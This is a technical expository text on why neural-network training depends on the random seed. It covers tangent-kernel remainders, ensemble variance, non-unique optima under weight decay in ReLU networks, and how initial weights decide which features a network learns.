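Here k is the limiting NTK, K is its matrix on the training inputs, and f₀(X) lists the untrained network's outputs on them. The linear model only has to fit the residual y − f₀(X). Kernel regression on this residual predicts k(x, X)K⁻¹(y − f₀(X)) at an input x, and adding f₀(x) gives the formula. *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019) notes that the original proof that the kernel stays constant covered only finite training times, and that Arora and colleagues later removed this restriction for squared loss.

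The kernel no longer depends on the seed, but f₀ still does. At a training input, the last two terms cancel, so every seed gives the target. At other inputs they generally do not cancel, and the remainder is the part of the starting function that the training examples do not constrain. In the one-point example without a penalty, k(x, x′) = x·x′. With starting weights (3, 0) and the new input (1, 0), the formula gives 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5, the value gradient descent reached from those weights.

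This remainder does not shrink as the network gets wider. The kernel is a sum over the m units divided by m, so its randomness averages away. The output is a sum of terms with random signs divided by only √m, so its variance stays the same size, and by the central limit theorem f₀ becomes a random Gaussian function. Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks at width 50 and ten at width 1,000 on four points of a circle. The spread of their predictions was similar at both widths and close to the theoretical value.

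An ℓ2 penalty on the displacement θ − θ₀ does not remove the dependence on the seed either. It makes the correction unique, but the network still adds that correction to f₀, its random function at initialisation.

### Removing the starting function

One remedy is to make the network start from zero output, either by subtracting its initial output f₀(x) throughout training or by pairing each hidden unit with a copy that has the same bⱼ and the opposite aⱼ. The paired units cancel at the start but still have gradients. In the infinite-width limit, every seed then gives k(x, X)K⁻¹y, the limit of kernel ridge regression as its penalty shrinks to zero.

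Averaging many runs leads to the same function, because f₀ has mean zero over seeds. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, treat a finite ensemble as a sample estimate of the mean over seeds, so its random error falls as one over the square root of the number of members. They prove that if the training set includes every rotated copy of each example, the infinite ensemble's predictions respect the rotation at every input and every stage of training. The individual members' predictions generally do not, because each member has its own remainder.

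Some users want this remaining dependence on the seed, because disagreement between ensemble members can measure uncertainty. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) showed that the spread from f₀ alone does not match the uncertainty of a Bayesian model with the NTK as its prior covariance. To make the two match, they added a second random function to each network and kept it fixed during training.

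### Two sources of variance at finite width

At finite width both the kernel and f₀ vary with the seed. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the variance of linearised networks accordingly:

| Source of the variance | Behaviour as the width m grows |
|---|---|
| f₀, with the kernel held at its average | tends to a fixed, generally non-zero value |
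| the random kernel, with f₀ removed | falls as 1/m |
| the interaction of the two, and their correlation | falls as 1/m |
| everything else | falls as 1/m² |

They derived the split for one hidden layer and extended it to deeper networks with an informal argument. In ensembles of 100 linearised networks, trained on 100 images of digits or of everyday objects, the kernel terms fell at the predicted rate at every depth they tried, but still made up a visible share of the variance in fairly wide networks.

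Kobayashi and colleagues also switched off each source of variation separately. Subtracting f₀ leaves only the variation in the kernel. To keep only the variation in f₀, they gave all members the same initial weights, subtracted that network's starting function and added the output of a different untrained network to each member. For linearised convolutional networks trained on 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set, they measured how well disagreement between members identifies images from other data sets (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kernel variation did better on house numbers, scoring 0.567 against 0.510 for variation in f₀, but worse on indoor and outdoor scenes, scoring 0.693 against 0.764. Ordinary gradient descent on the full, non-linear networks produced nearly the same pattern.

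### What the seed changes

In all these models, the features are fixed before training uses any labels, so changing the labels would change only the features' weights. The seed determines which random units, or which gradients ∇f₀(x), are available to a finite model, and in the tangent-kernel case it also determines f₀.

Chizat and colleagues illustrated the contrast by training two-layer networks on data generated by a network with three hidden units. Outside the lazy regime, the trained network's units turned towards the directions of those three units. In the lazy regime, the network also reached almost zero training loss, but its units barely moved and did not find the directions. A different seed there gives a different random sample of directions, so two runs can differ even though neither has learned features from the data. Width alone does not force a network into this regime, because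 with an output scale of 1/m instead of 1/√m the hidden units can keep moving even in the infinite-width limit.

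## Why weight decay does not give a neural network one solution

Neural networks usually train with the same ℓ2 penalty that gives a kernel method its single solution. It does not have the same effect there, because the weights of different layers multiply one another and the prediction is no longer linear in them. The earlier two-weight model, now written f(x) = uvx, is enough to show this. With one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, and a penalty of λ = 0.1, the objective is

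J(u, v) = (uv − 1)² + 0.1(u² + v²).

Among pairs with the same product, u² + v² is smallest when |u| = |v|, where it equals 2|uv|. The lowest objective for a given product is therefore (uv − 1)² + 0.2|uv|, which is smallest at uv = 0.9. This gives two global minima, (0.949, 0.949) and (−0.949, −0.949), both with J = 0.19. The objective is 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), so it is not convex, as was also the case without the penalty. The starting point determines only which of the two pairs gradient descent reaches, and both give f(x) = 0.9x.

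A stronger penalty does not restore convexity in any useful way. At the origin, the loss has a curvature of −2 along u = v, and the penalty adds only 0.2. Cancelling the downward curvature requires λ ≥ 1, but the best product, 1 − λ, has fallen to zero by then, so the only minimum left is the zero function.

*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) proves a similar result for networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). If the penalty is too strong for the scale of the output, the zero network is the only global minimum once the network is wide enough. Even then, the result of training can depend on the optimiser. In experiments on a yacht data set, stochastic gradient descent shrank the weights to zero, as the theorem predicts. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, did not, even after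 a million passes through the data with the same penalty in the loss.

### Symmetries of the weights

Flipping the signs of u and v turns one minimum into the other without changing the function. Networks of ReLU units have several such symmetries, which change the weights but not the function. A hidden unit contributes a·max(0, b·x), where b is its vector of incoming weights and a is its outgoing weight. Multiplying b by a positive number γ and dividing a by γ leaves the output unchanged, so without a penalty every unit has infinitely many equivalent versions. The penalty reduces these to one, the version in which |a| equals the length of b (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020, *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*).

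The penalty does not remove the other symmetries. Reordering the units leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so all m! orderings of an optimal network's units are equally good. Splitting a unit in two also leaves the sum unchanged. Dividing a unit's input and output weights by √2 halves both its output and its squared weights, so two such copies can replace the original. Unequal splits work too, so a network with spare units has a continuous family of optimal weights for the same function.

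Eshima and Yamada calculated the dimension of the set of optimal weights for networks with a single number as input and no bias terms. A network with m hidden units has 2m weights. Without a penalty, the optimal weights form an unbounded set of dimension 2m − 2, and with weight decay they form a bounded set of dimension m − 2, provided the network is wide enough. At m = 1,000, weight decay therefore reduces the dimension from 1,998 to 998. All the remaining optimal weights compute the same function, because such a network has only two slopes, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and the regularised problem has a single best value for each.

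### When the functions differ

With two products instead of one, the starting point can change the function as well. Let

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂,

with one training example, x = (1, 1) and y = 2, and a penalty of 0.1 on each squared weight. Writing β₁ = u₁v₁ and β₂ = u₂v₂, the function is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, a linear model with the same two features as in the kernel examples. The smallest penalty that can produce a given β₁ and β₂ is 0.2(|β₁| + |β₂|), by the same argument as before. An ℓ2 penalty on the weights has become an ℓ1 penalty on the products. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) states the general result: a network with one such product per input, trained with weight decay on both factors, is equivalent to the lasso.

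The objective in terms of the products β₁ and β₂ is (β₁ + β₂ − 2)² + 0.2(|β₁| + |β₂|), and every non-negative pair that sums to 1.9 minimises it. Their predictions at the new input (1, 0) range from 0 to 1.9.

Gradient descent picks one of them according to its starting point. Suppose that u₁ = v₁ and u₂ = v₂ at the start. Each step of size η then multiplies all four weights by the same factor,

1 + η(2(2 − β₁ − β₂) − 0.2),

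so the ratio u₁ : u₂ never changes. A run that starts with u₁ = 0.3 and u₂ = 0.1 keeps the ratio 3 : 1, which makes the products 9 : 1, and it ends at β = (1.71, 0.19). A run that starts with 0.1 and 0.3 ends at (0.19, 1.71). Both predict 1.9 on the training example and reach the same objective value, 0.39, but at (1, 0) one predicts 1.71 and the other 0.19.

The optimal weights with uᵢ = vᵢ lie on the circle u₁² + u₂² = 1.9, and a run moves straight away from the origin until it reaches the circle. Averaging the predictions of the two runs gives β = (0.95, 0.95), which is also optimal, but averaging their weights gives a worse objective of 0.53, because the midpoint of two points on a circle lies inside it.

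Any initial difference between uᵢ and vᵢ fades during training if the steps are small, while the sums u₁ + v₁ and u₂ + v₂ keep their ratio. The final products are proportional to the squares of these sums. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, every direction in the plane of the two sums is equally likely, and one feature ends up with more than nine tenths of the total in about 41 per cent of runs. Making all the starting weights smaller does not change this figure. The two products grow at the same rate here, so the initial imbalance persists without growing, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's networks the leading feature grows faster and comes to dominate.

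### A ReLU network as a group lasso

The same inequality applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Ergen and Pilanci (2020) use it in *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* to show that, if every hidden vector b is rescaled to length 1, minimising the squared weights is equivalent to minimising the sum of the absolute values |a| of the outgoing weights. This problem is still hard because the vectors b can point in any direction, but Pilanci and Ergen (2020) proved that it can be converted into a convex one.

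The conversion relies on a ReLU unit being linear wherever it is switched on. A unit's activation pattern is the set of training inputs on which it is positive, and it outputs zero on the rest. With n training inputs, the number of possible patterns is finite but can be very large, growing roughly as n to the power of the data's dimension. Units that share a pattern and the sign of their outgoing weight can be treated as a group, whose combined output on the training inputs depends only on the vector w = |a₁|b₁ + |a₂|b₂ + …, summed over its units. When the penalty is λ/2 times the squared weights, the group's penalty is at least λ‖w‖ by the triangle inequality. A single unit with |a| = √‖w‖ and b = w/√‖w‖ achieves that minimum.

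The training problem therefore becomes a search for one vector per pattern and sign, minimising

loss + λ(‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + …),

where each wᵢ must actually produce its own pattern on the training inputs. The predictions on those inputs are linear in the vectors, and the pattern conditions are linear inequalities, so the problem is convex. The two problems have the same lowest value if the network has at least m* hidden units, for a threshold m* that is never more than n + 1. Statisticians call this form of penalty a group lasso. It adds up the lengths of whole groups of weights, and so tends to set entire groups to zero, which here removes hidden units.

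On the training data, a ReLU network trained with weight decay is therefore a linear model over features that the data fix in advance. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes these features as a fixed dictionary, with coefficients optimised by a convex program. Weight decay on both layers adds a penalty of ‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + … to this program, the sum of the coefficient vectors' lengths. If the penalty were the sum of their squared lengths, the objective would be strictly convex and the vectors unique, as in kernel ridge regression.

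### What all optimal networks share

The average of two solutions of the convex problem also meets the pattern conditions, so the averaging argument from the kernel proof still gives part of the result. If the loss is strictly convex in the predictions, all optimal networks make the same predictions on the training data, as with the lasso. Mishkin and Pilanci (2023) add in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* that these networks all have the same sum of squared weights, so neither the loss nor the penalty distinguishes them.

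The vectors for a single pattern must also point the same way in every solution. If they pointed in different directions in two solutions, their average would be shorter than the average of their lengths, and the averaged solution would again be better. The proof does not fix the amount of weight on each pattern, which can vary. Mishkin and Pilanci's description of the optimal set follows from these facts. Apart from reordering and splitting, every optimal network consists of units from the same finite set, whose directions the training problem determines. The networks differ only in how much of each unit they use, and the total must give the one optimal fit.

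Whether the optimal network is unique depends on the outputs of each unit in the stock on the n training inputs. If these lists of outputs are linearly independent, only one combination of units produces the optimal fit, and the network is unique up to reordering and splitting units. If they are dependent, weight can shift from some units to others without changing any training prediction or the penalty, which gives a set of optimal networks that no reordering can turn into one another. Mishkin and Pilanci use the same shifts to prune networks. They shift weight along a dependency until some unit's weight reaches zero, remove that unit, and repeat until the optimal network has at most n units.

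A small example comes from Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*. The training inputs are −√3 and √3, and both targets are 1. Each hidden unit computes a·max(0, bx + c), and the objective is half the sum of the squared errors plus 0.05 times the sum of all squared weights, including the offsets c. One optimal network uses a single unit with b = 0 and predicts 0.95 everywhere. Another uses two units,

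f(x) = 0.475·max(0, (√3x + 1)/2) + 0.475·max(0, (−√3x + 1)/2),

each of which is active on only one training input. Both networks predict 0.95 on the training inputs and have an objective of 0.0975. At x = 0 the constant network predicts 0.95 and the two-unit network 0.475, and at x = 10 the predictions are 0.95 and 4.35.

These networks contain different features, a constant in one and a pair of ramps in the other. In the uniqueness test, the constant unit outputs (1, 1) on the two inputs, and the ramps output (0, 2) and (2, 0). The first list is half the sum of the other two, so the three lists are linearly dependent.

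The optimal solutions depend on the number of hidden units. With one unit, only the constant function is optimal. With two units, the constant function and the pair of ramps are both optimal, but no path of optimal weights connects them. Training then ends at the pair of ramps if each unit starts out active on a different input with a positive outgoing weight, and at the constant function if both units start close to constant. With three units, every mixture of the two functions is optimal, and the optimal weights form one connected set. Kim and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The optimal weights are isolated points at the smallest sufficient width, and at some width no greater than n + 1 they become a single connected set, which can still contain many different functions.

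### How common the ties are

The tie in this example depends on the exact positions of the inputs. If they move from ±√3 ≈ ±1.732 to ±1.7, the objective is 0.0975 for the constant function and 0.0988 for the pair of ramps, so only the constant is optimal. Kim and colleagues conjecture that such ties occur only on a negligible set of data sets, as they do for the lasso with continuous data. But for a network with two hidden units, the ramps are still a local minimum at ±1.7. Each ramp stays inactive on the other's input when its weights change slightly, so gradient descent that starts near the ramps stays there. The starting point can therefore determine which function the network learns, even when the best function is unique.

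Ties between solutions are more robust if the penalty leaves out the offsets. For example, Ergen and Pilanci consider training inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with targets 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1. They look for the smallest weights that fit these targets exactly, which is the limit of a very weak penalty. One solution joins the points with straight lines, so it predicts 1 at x = 0.5. Another rises from the point at 0 to a peak of 2 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 1 at x = 1. Both solutions have the same sum of absolute outgoing weights, 8, when every hidden slope is scaled to ±1.

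The two solutions have equal penalties because, in this example, the smallest penalty for a curve depends only on its total change in slope. The straight-line solution's slope falls by 2 at x = 0 and by 2 again at x = 1, while the peaked solution's slope falls by 4 at x = 0.5. Small changes to the targets leave the bends at x = 0 and x = 1 in the same direction, so the penalties stay equal. Ergen and Pilanci also construct infinitely many solutions for the version with a positive penalty.

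Other researchers have proved uniqueness for networks with one-dimensional inputs, a penalty that includes the offsets, and an extra unpenalised linear term. Kim and colleagues show that the guarantee fails if any of these three conditions is missing. For two-dimensional inputs, they construct data sets with several minimum-norm solutions even when the network has the linear term. In one of their one-dimensional examples without the linear term, gradient descent on networks with 10 hidden units found different members of a continuous family of solutions.

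Mishkin and Pilanci trained a two-layer ReLU network on each of ten small classification data sets from a public repository, used their description of the optimal set to move to other optimal networks, and recorded the test accuracy. The gap between the best and worst networks ranged from 5 to 26 percentage points and was at least 14 points on eight of the ten data sets. On a data set about horses with colic, accuracy ranged from 59 to 85 per cent, even though the networks had the same training loss and penalty. The experiment measures the width of the optimal set rather than the variation between seeds, because one of the searches deliberately used the test data to choose a good network. Random starts may reach only a small part of that range. The gaps are also in some tension with the conjecture that ties are negligible, but real data often contain discrete or repeated values, and a result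 about almost all data sets need not hold for such data.

### Runs that do not reach the optimum

Everything above assumes that training finds a global minimum, which gradient descent on a ReLU network need not do. Wang and colleagues' smallest example has one hidden unit, one training example with x = 1 and y = 1, and the objective

(1 − max(0, u)·a)² + ½(u² + a²).

Its only global minimum is at u = a = 0.707, with a value of 0.75. But if u starts below zero, the unit is off on the only training input, so the gradient of the loss is zero. The penalty then shrinks both weights, and training converges to (0, 0), with a value of 1. At x = 1, the network predicts 0.5 at the global minimum and 0 at (0, 0).

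The point (0, 0) is stationary, meaning that the gradient there gives no direction to move in, but it isn't a local minimum, since increasing u and a together lowers the objective. Wang and colleagues show that every such stationary point of a two-layer ReLU network is the global optimum of a smaller convex problem with only some of the activation patterns. In the example, the smaller problem contains only the pattern "off", and its best function is zero. Mishkin and Pilanci similarly extend their description of the optimal set to all stationary points, and the fit on the training data is unique for each subset of patterns.

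The seed can therefore influence which activation patterns a trained two-layer ReLU network contains, and so which convex problem the run solves. If that problem has several solutions, the seed can also determine which one the run reaches. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) finds that units with the same activation pattern follow the same training path up to rescaling. A unit's initial pattern therefore largely determines how it first moves. The paper also finds that weight decay gives a favourable loss landscape only if the network is very wide and its initial weights are large.

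In *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022) compared stochastic gradient descent with their solver for the convex problem on an artificial classification task that a network could solve perfectly. Four of ten runs of stochastic gradient descent stopped at stationary points that were not optimal, while the convex solver's runs were nearly identical and all reached perfect accuracy. Listing every activation pattern is usually impossible, so such a solver uses a random sample of them. Its result can therefore depend on the seed, as in a random-feature model, but in this experiment the seed made almost no difference.

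### Non-convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient

A common explanation for seed dependence is that neural networks have non-convex losses. The examples with the training point x = (1, 1) and y = 2 show why this explanation is incomplete. All four models in the table compute a function of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and all use λ = 0.1:

| Model | Objective in the weights | Resulting penalty on w | Best prediction at (1, 0) |
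|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, ℓ2 penalty | convex | 0.1(w₁² + w₂²) | 0.952 |
| One layer, ℓ1 penalty | convex | 0.1(\|w₁\| + \|w₂\|) | anything from 0 to 1.95 |
| Two fully connected linear layers, ℓ2 penalty | not convex | 0.2√(w₁² + w₂²) | 0.965 |
| Two separate products, ℓ2 penalty | not convex | 0.2(\|w₁\| + \|w₂\|) | anything from 0 to 1.9 |

The ℓ1 model is convex, but its solution still depends on where training starts, so non-convexity is not necessary for seed dependence. The fully connected linear network has a non-convex objective and many equivalent settings of its weights, but all its global minima compute the same function, so non-convexity is not sufficient either. Each hidden unit is connected to both inputs, so by the triangle inequality the smallest combined penalty that produces a given w is proportional to the length of w. Any two optimal vectors make the same training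 prediction and have the same length. If they pointed in different directions, their average would make the same prediction with a smaller penalty, so they must be equal.

The minima of a linear network can all compute the same function even without a penalty. Braun and colleagues show that, if the hidden layer is not too narrow, every minimum of the squared loss for a two-layer linear network corresponds to a solution of one-layer linear regression, which is a convex problem. When the inputs vary in every direction, that regression has one solution, so all the network's minima compute it. The single training point (1, 1) does not meet this condition, so the minima of the network in the table compute the same function only with the penalty.

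Unlike a kernel method, a neural network does not solve a strictly convex problem over fixed features. Weight decay is strictly convex in the weights, but the loss depends on products of weights, so the full objective need not be convex. When weight decay is rewritten as a penalty on the function, several functions may tie for the minimum. In ReLU networks, gradient descent can also stop at a suboptimal function if it works with too few activation patterns.

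### Deeper networks

Adding a third factor to each product changes the set of solutions again. For f(x) = u₁v₁z₁x₁ + u₂v₂z₂x₂, the smallest sum of squares that gives a product β is 3|β|^(2/3), so the penalty on the function becomes 0.3(|β₁|^(2/3) + |β₂|^(2/3)). For a given sum β₁ + β₂, this penalty is lower when one product is zero than when both are nonzero. On the same training example, there are exactly two optimal functions, β = (1.92, 0) and β = (0, 1.92), each of which uses only one feature and has an objective of 0.47. Their average has an objective of 0.59, so it is not optimal. The average of two optimal functions was also optimal with two factors, but with three the penalty is not convex even as a function of β.

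For this reason, convex versions of deeper networks need changes to the architecture, the penalty or both. In *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021), Ergen and Pilanci prove that training a network that adds the outputs of several parallel ReLU sub-networks is equivalent to a convex problem. Kim and colleagues study parallel three-layer networks with a penalty on cubed lengths instead of squared ones. Because (p³ + q³ + r³)/3 is at least pqr, the smallest penalty for a given product of lengths is proportional to that product, as it is with squares for two layers. They show that the first-layer weights of an optimal network can point in only finitely many directions.

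More recent work covers other special cases. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) treats parallel deep networks with threshold units, whose output depends only on whether their input passes a threshold. Weight decay can shrink the inner weights of these networks towards zero without changing the function, so the problem has the same optimal value as one with a penalty on the outer layer only. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) examines the set of solutions for deep linear networks with weight decay. With squared loss and no penalty, these networks have a single best overall function, which depends on averages of products of the training inputs and targets. None of these results describes all the optimal weights of an ordinary deep ReLU network, in which every layer feeds the whole of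 the next.

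## How the initial weights decide which features are learned

In the earlier model with two separate products, the starting weights determined which function gradient descent reached, but training kept the initial ratio between the features, so a small lead stayed small. In many networks, the growth of features accelerates instead, so a slight initial lead widens until one feature dominates. Two runs with slightly different starting weights can therefore learn different features.

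### How a small lead becomes a large one

Let a be a unit's alignment with a feature, meaning the inner product of the unit's weight vector with the feature's direction. Suppose that it grows at the rate

da/dt = a²,

so that doubling the alignment makes it grow four times as fast. The solution is a(t) = a₀/(1 − a₀t), where a₀ is the starting value. By t = 9, an alignment that starts at 0.11 reaches 11, while one that starts at 0.10 reaches only 1. The initial lead of 10 per cent has become elevenfold. If the rate were a instead of a², both alignments would grow by the same factor, about 8,100, and the lead would still be 10 per cent.

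Under the a² rule, every reciprocal 1/a falls by exactly 1 per unit of time. The two reciprocals start at 9.09 and 10, so they stay 0.91 apart. Once the smaller one is close to zero, that gap makes the ratio between the two values of a very large.

In a network, growth stops when the model fits the data. A simple way to include this is to multiply each growth rate by the remaining error. If two features both help to fit one target, and the remaining error is 1 − a₁ − a₂, then

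da₁/dt = (1 − a₁ − a₂)a₁² and da₂/dt = (1 − a₁ − a₂)a₂².

The gap between the reciprocals still stays constant, and growth ends when a₁ + a₂ = 1. The result depends on how small the starting values are, even though the lead is 10 per cent in every row:

| Starting values | Final values if growth follows a² | Final values if growth follows a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
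| 0.011 and 0.010 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 0.0011 and 0.0010 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.52 and 0.48 |

Under the a² rule, smaller starting weights leave more time for the lead to widen before the error reaches zero.

Accelerating growth can come from the activation function σ. A unit's alignment a with a feature grows in proportion to the slope σ′(a), which is proportional to a² when σ(a) = a³. Accelerating growth can also come from multiplying three or more trained factors. If f(x) = uvz·x and the three factors are equal, each grows in proportion to the product of the other two, which is u². With two factors, growth is proportional to u, which preserves ratios but does not amplify them.

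### Data with two features per class

Allen-Zhu and Li first describe a toy version of their data with two classes and four features. Features v₁ and v₂ indicate class 1, and v₃ and v₄ indicate class 2. In class 1, 80 per cent of examples contain both v₁ and v₂ with weight 1, 10 per cent contain v₁ but not v₂, and 10 per cent contain v₂ but not v₁. Each example also contains one feature from the other class with weight 0.1, as when a car's headlight looks a little like a cat's eye. Class 2 follows the same pattern. Examples with both of their class's features are called multi-view. The other 20 per cent are called single-view, such as a photograph of a car from the front with the wheels out of sight.

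The theorem uses a larger version with k classes. Each example consists of k² patches, like small squares cut from an image, and each patch is a vector with many more than k entries. Every class has two feature vectors, and all 2k of them have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. In a multi-view example, each of the class's two features has a total weight of at least 1. In a single-view example, one of the two, picked at random, has a total weight of at least 1 and the other is weaker. A few features of other classes also appear, with a total weight of at most 0.4 each. The proportion of single-view examples in the data is μ, which is 20 per cent in the toy version.

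Every patch also contains random noise and small traces of the features. A linear classifier fails because these traces can add up to more than the real feature. With 100 classes there are 10,000 patches, each with up to 0.001 of a given feature, so the traces can total 10, while the real feature has a weight of about 1. If the model raises each patch's response to the fourth power before adding, the traces contribute at most 10,000 × 0.001⁴, or 0.00000001. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that kernel methods in general cannot learn this kind of data efficiently.

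### The network

The network has m units for each class i, and its score for the class is

Fᵢ(X) = the sum of σ(w·x) over the class's m weight vectors w and all patches x.

The network is convolutional because the same weights apply to every patch. The activation σ is a smoothed ReLU. It is zero for negative inputs, equals z⁴/(4ϱ³) for inputs z between 0 and a small threshold ϱ, and is linear with slope 1 above ϱ.

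Two units per class, one for each feature, would be enough to classify the data. The theorem assumes many more, with m units for each of the k classes, where m is between a power of log k and k. If a trained network lacks a feature, the cause is therefore not a shortage of units. The initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/k, so with 1,000 classes, a unit's initial alignment with a feature is typically about 0.03 in size. The network then trains by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification.

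### Two phases of training

For a training example of class i, gradient descent moves each of that class's weight vectors by an amount proportional to

(1 − p) × the sum of σ′(w·x)x over the patches x,

where p is the probability that the network currently gives to the correct class. A patch that contains the feature v therefore raises the alignment a = w·v in proportion to σ′(a), which is (a/ϱ)³ below the threshold. This growth accelerates even faster than the a² rule. If two alignments start at 0.11 and 0.10 and grow at the rate a³, the smaller one is still at 0.24 when the larger one reaches 11.

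Which of a class's two features the network learns depends on how closely each feature's best-aligned unit matches it at the start. Only units whose starting alignment is close to the largest learn anything useful, and the rest stay near their initial size. In the toy version, the network quickly learns either v₁ or v₂, each with probability one half, and likewise either v₃ or v₄. It then classifies 90 per cent of the training examples correctly, namely all the multi-view examples and half of the single-view ones.

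As the network becomes confident on the multi-view examples, the factor 1 − p falls towards zero and their gradient fades. The network's response to the unlearned feature stops growing, although all these examples contain it, because the network already classifies them with the other feature. The remaining 10 per cent of the examples contain only the unlearned feature, and the network fits them in the second phase by memorising their noise. Each example's noise is a random direction in a very high-dimensional space, so it is nearly perpendicular to the noise of every other example, and a unit can respond to it with little effect on its response to the others. Training accuracy reaches 100 per cent, but test accuracy stays at 90 per cent because new examples contain different noise.

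This second phase requires that few examples are left over, because the network would eventually learn the missing feature if many leftover examples contained it. In the theorem's main setting, the training set has about k^1.2 single-view examples. With 1,000 classes, that is about four per class, and about two of those lack the learned feature. The proportion μ shrinks as one over a power of k, so the toy version's 20 per cent is only an illustration.

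### The single-model theorem

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for large enough k and with probability close to 1, the trained network classifies every training example correctly and has an error rate between 0.49μ and 0.51μ on new examples. For nearly every class, their proof identifies from the initial weights alone which of the two features the network will learn and which it will not.

The error is close to half of μ because, whichever feature the network misses in a class, half of that class's single-view examples rely on it, and the network gets those wrong. Networks from different seeds therefore have almost the same error rate but err on different examples. If each class's outcome is an independent coin toss, two networks learn the same feature in about half of the classes. Both are wrong on a quarter of the single-view examples, and exactly one of them is wrong on another half, so averaging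 several networks can correct many of the errors.

The result also holds with weight decay if the penalty is not too strong. Such a penalty does not remove the effect of the initial weights, whereas an ℓ2 penalty in a kernel method does.

### When one feature is stronger

The theorem allows one of the two features to be consistently stronger, and its proof shows how a larger starting alignment can make up for lower strength. Suppose the two alignments grow at the rates S₁a₁³ and S₂a₂³, where S measures a feature's strength in the data. An alignment that starts at a₀ rises sharply at about the time 1/(2Sa₀²), so the feature with the larger Sa₀² is learned first. A feature with half the strength needs a starting alignment √2 times as large, or about 41 per cent more. Allen-Zhu and Li's criterion makes the same comparison but requires a small margin, which excludes near-ties.

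A feature's strength S depends on the fourth power of its weights, because σ contains a fourth power. If one feature's weights are 10 per cent larger, its S is 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46 times as large, and the other feature needs a starting alignment 21 per cent larger to win. With Gaussian initial weights and 100 units per class, the weaker feature wins in about 21 per cent of runs. If the stronger feature's weights are 50 per cent larger, the weaker one wins in about one run in 3,000, so networks from nearly all seeds learn the same feature.

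More units make the outcome more predictable. The largest of many Gaussian values varies little from one draw to the next, so the weaker feature rarely gets the head start it needs in a wide network. With 10,000 units per class, a 10 per cent disadvantage reduces the weaker feature's chance from 21 to about 4 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the chance is at least one over a fixed power of m, so it is never zero, but it might be too small to observe in a practical number of runs.

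Each network's error rate stays near half of μ even when all seeds learn the same feature, because that feature is missing from half of the single-view examples. We therefore can't tell from a stable error rate across seeds whether the networks learned the same features or different ones.

### Other assumptions

The theorem assumes perpendicular feature vectors, and Allen-Zhu and Li state that the result extends to nearly perpendicular ones. Strong overlap would weaken the effect. If v₁ and v₂ had an inner product of 0.5, a unit that had learned only v₁ would respond about half as strongly to v₂ as to v₁. The network could then classify many examples that contain only v₂, so two seeds would disagree less often.

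The shape of the activation also matters. The proof covers smoothed ReLUs that start as z to the power of 3 or more. With z², the slope is proportional to the alignment, so the initial ratio between two alignments would persist without growing. The initial alignments must also be below the threshold ϱ. Above it, the slope is constant, so two alignments grow by equal amounts and the larger one's relative lead shrinks.

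The theorem also requires the number of classes, k, to be "sufficiently large", and some of its settings are far from any real data set. In the main text, the weaker feature of a single-view example has a weight of about k^−0.01. For 1,000 classes this is 0.93, so the feature is hardly missing. It would take about 10³⁰ classes to reduce the weight to one half. The appendix allows a weight of k^−0.2, which is 0.25 for 1,000 classes. The theorem therefore proves that the mechanism exists but does not predict how large its effect is in a particular network.

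### Frequencies in modular addition

Researchers can follow the same kind of race more exactly in modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. When the modulus p is 23, the sum of 20 and 5 is 2. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 22 and has to pick their sum from the 23 possible answers.

Each hidden unit has one input weight for each of the 23 numbers from 0 to 22, so its weights can be drawn as a curve over those numbers. Any such curve is the sum of a constant and 11 cosine waves, which complete 1, 2, …, 11 full cycles over the range. A wave's frequency is its number of cycles, its magnitude is its height, and its phase is how far it is shifted sideways. A random curve contains all 11 frequencies in random amounts.

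He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU units on all 529 pairs of numbers. At the end, each unit's input weights formed a single cosine wave, and its output weights formed a wave of the same frequency with twice the phase. The doubling follows from trigonometry. If a unit has the input weights cos(ωj + φ) and squares its input, the result for the numbers x and y is

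(cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ))² = 2cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × (1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)).

The squared activation contains a wave in x + y with phase 2φ. Multiplying this wave by the matching output weights cos(ωj + 2φ) gives several terms, including cos(ω(x + y − j)), which is largest when j is the correct answer. The other terms depend on φ and cancel when many units with different phases add their outputs. The theory uses a squared activation for simplicity, but the trained ReLU network kept its perfect accuracy when He and colleagues replaced its activation with z².

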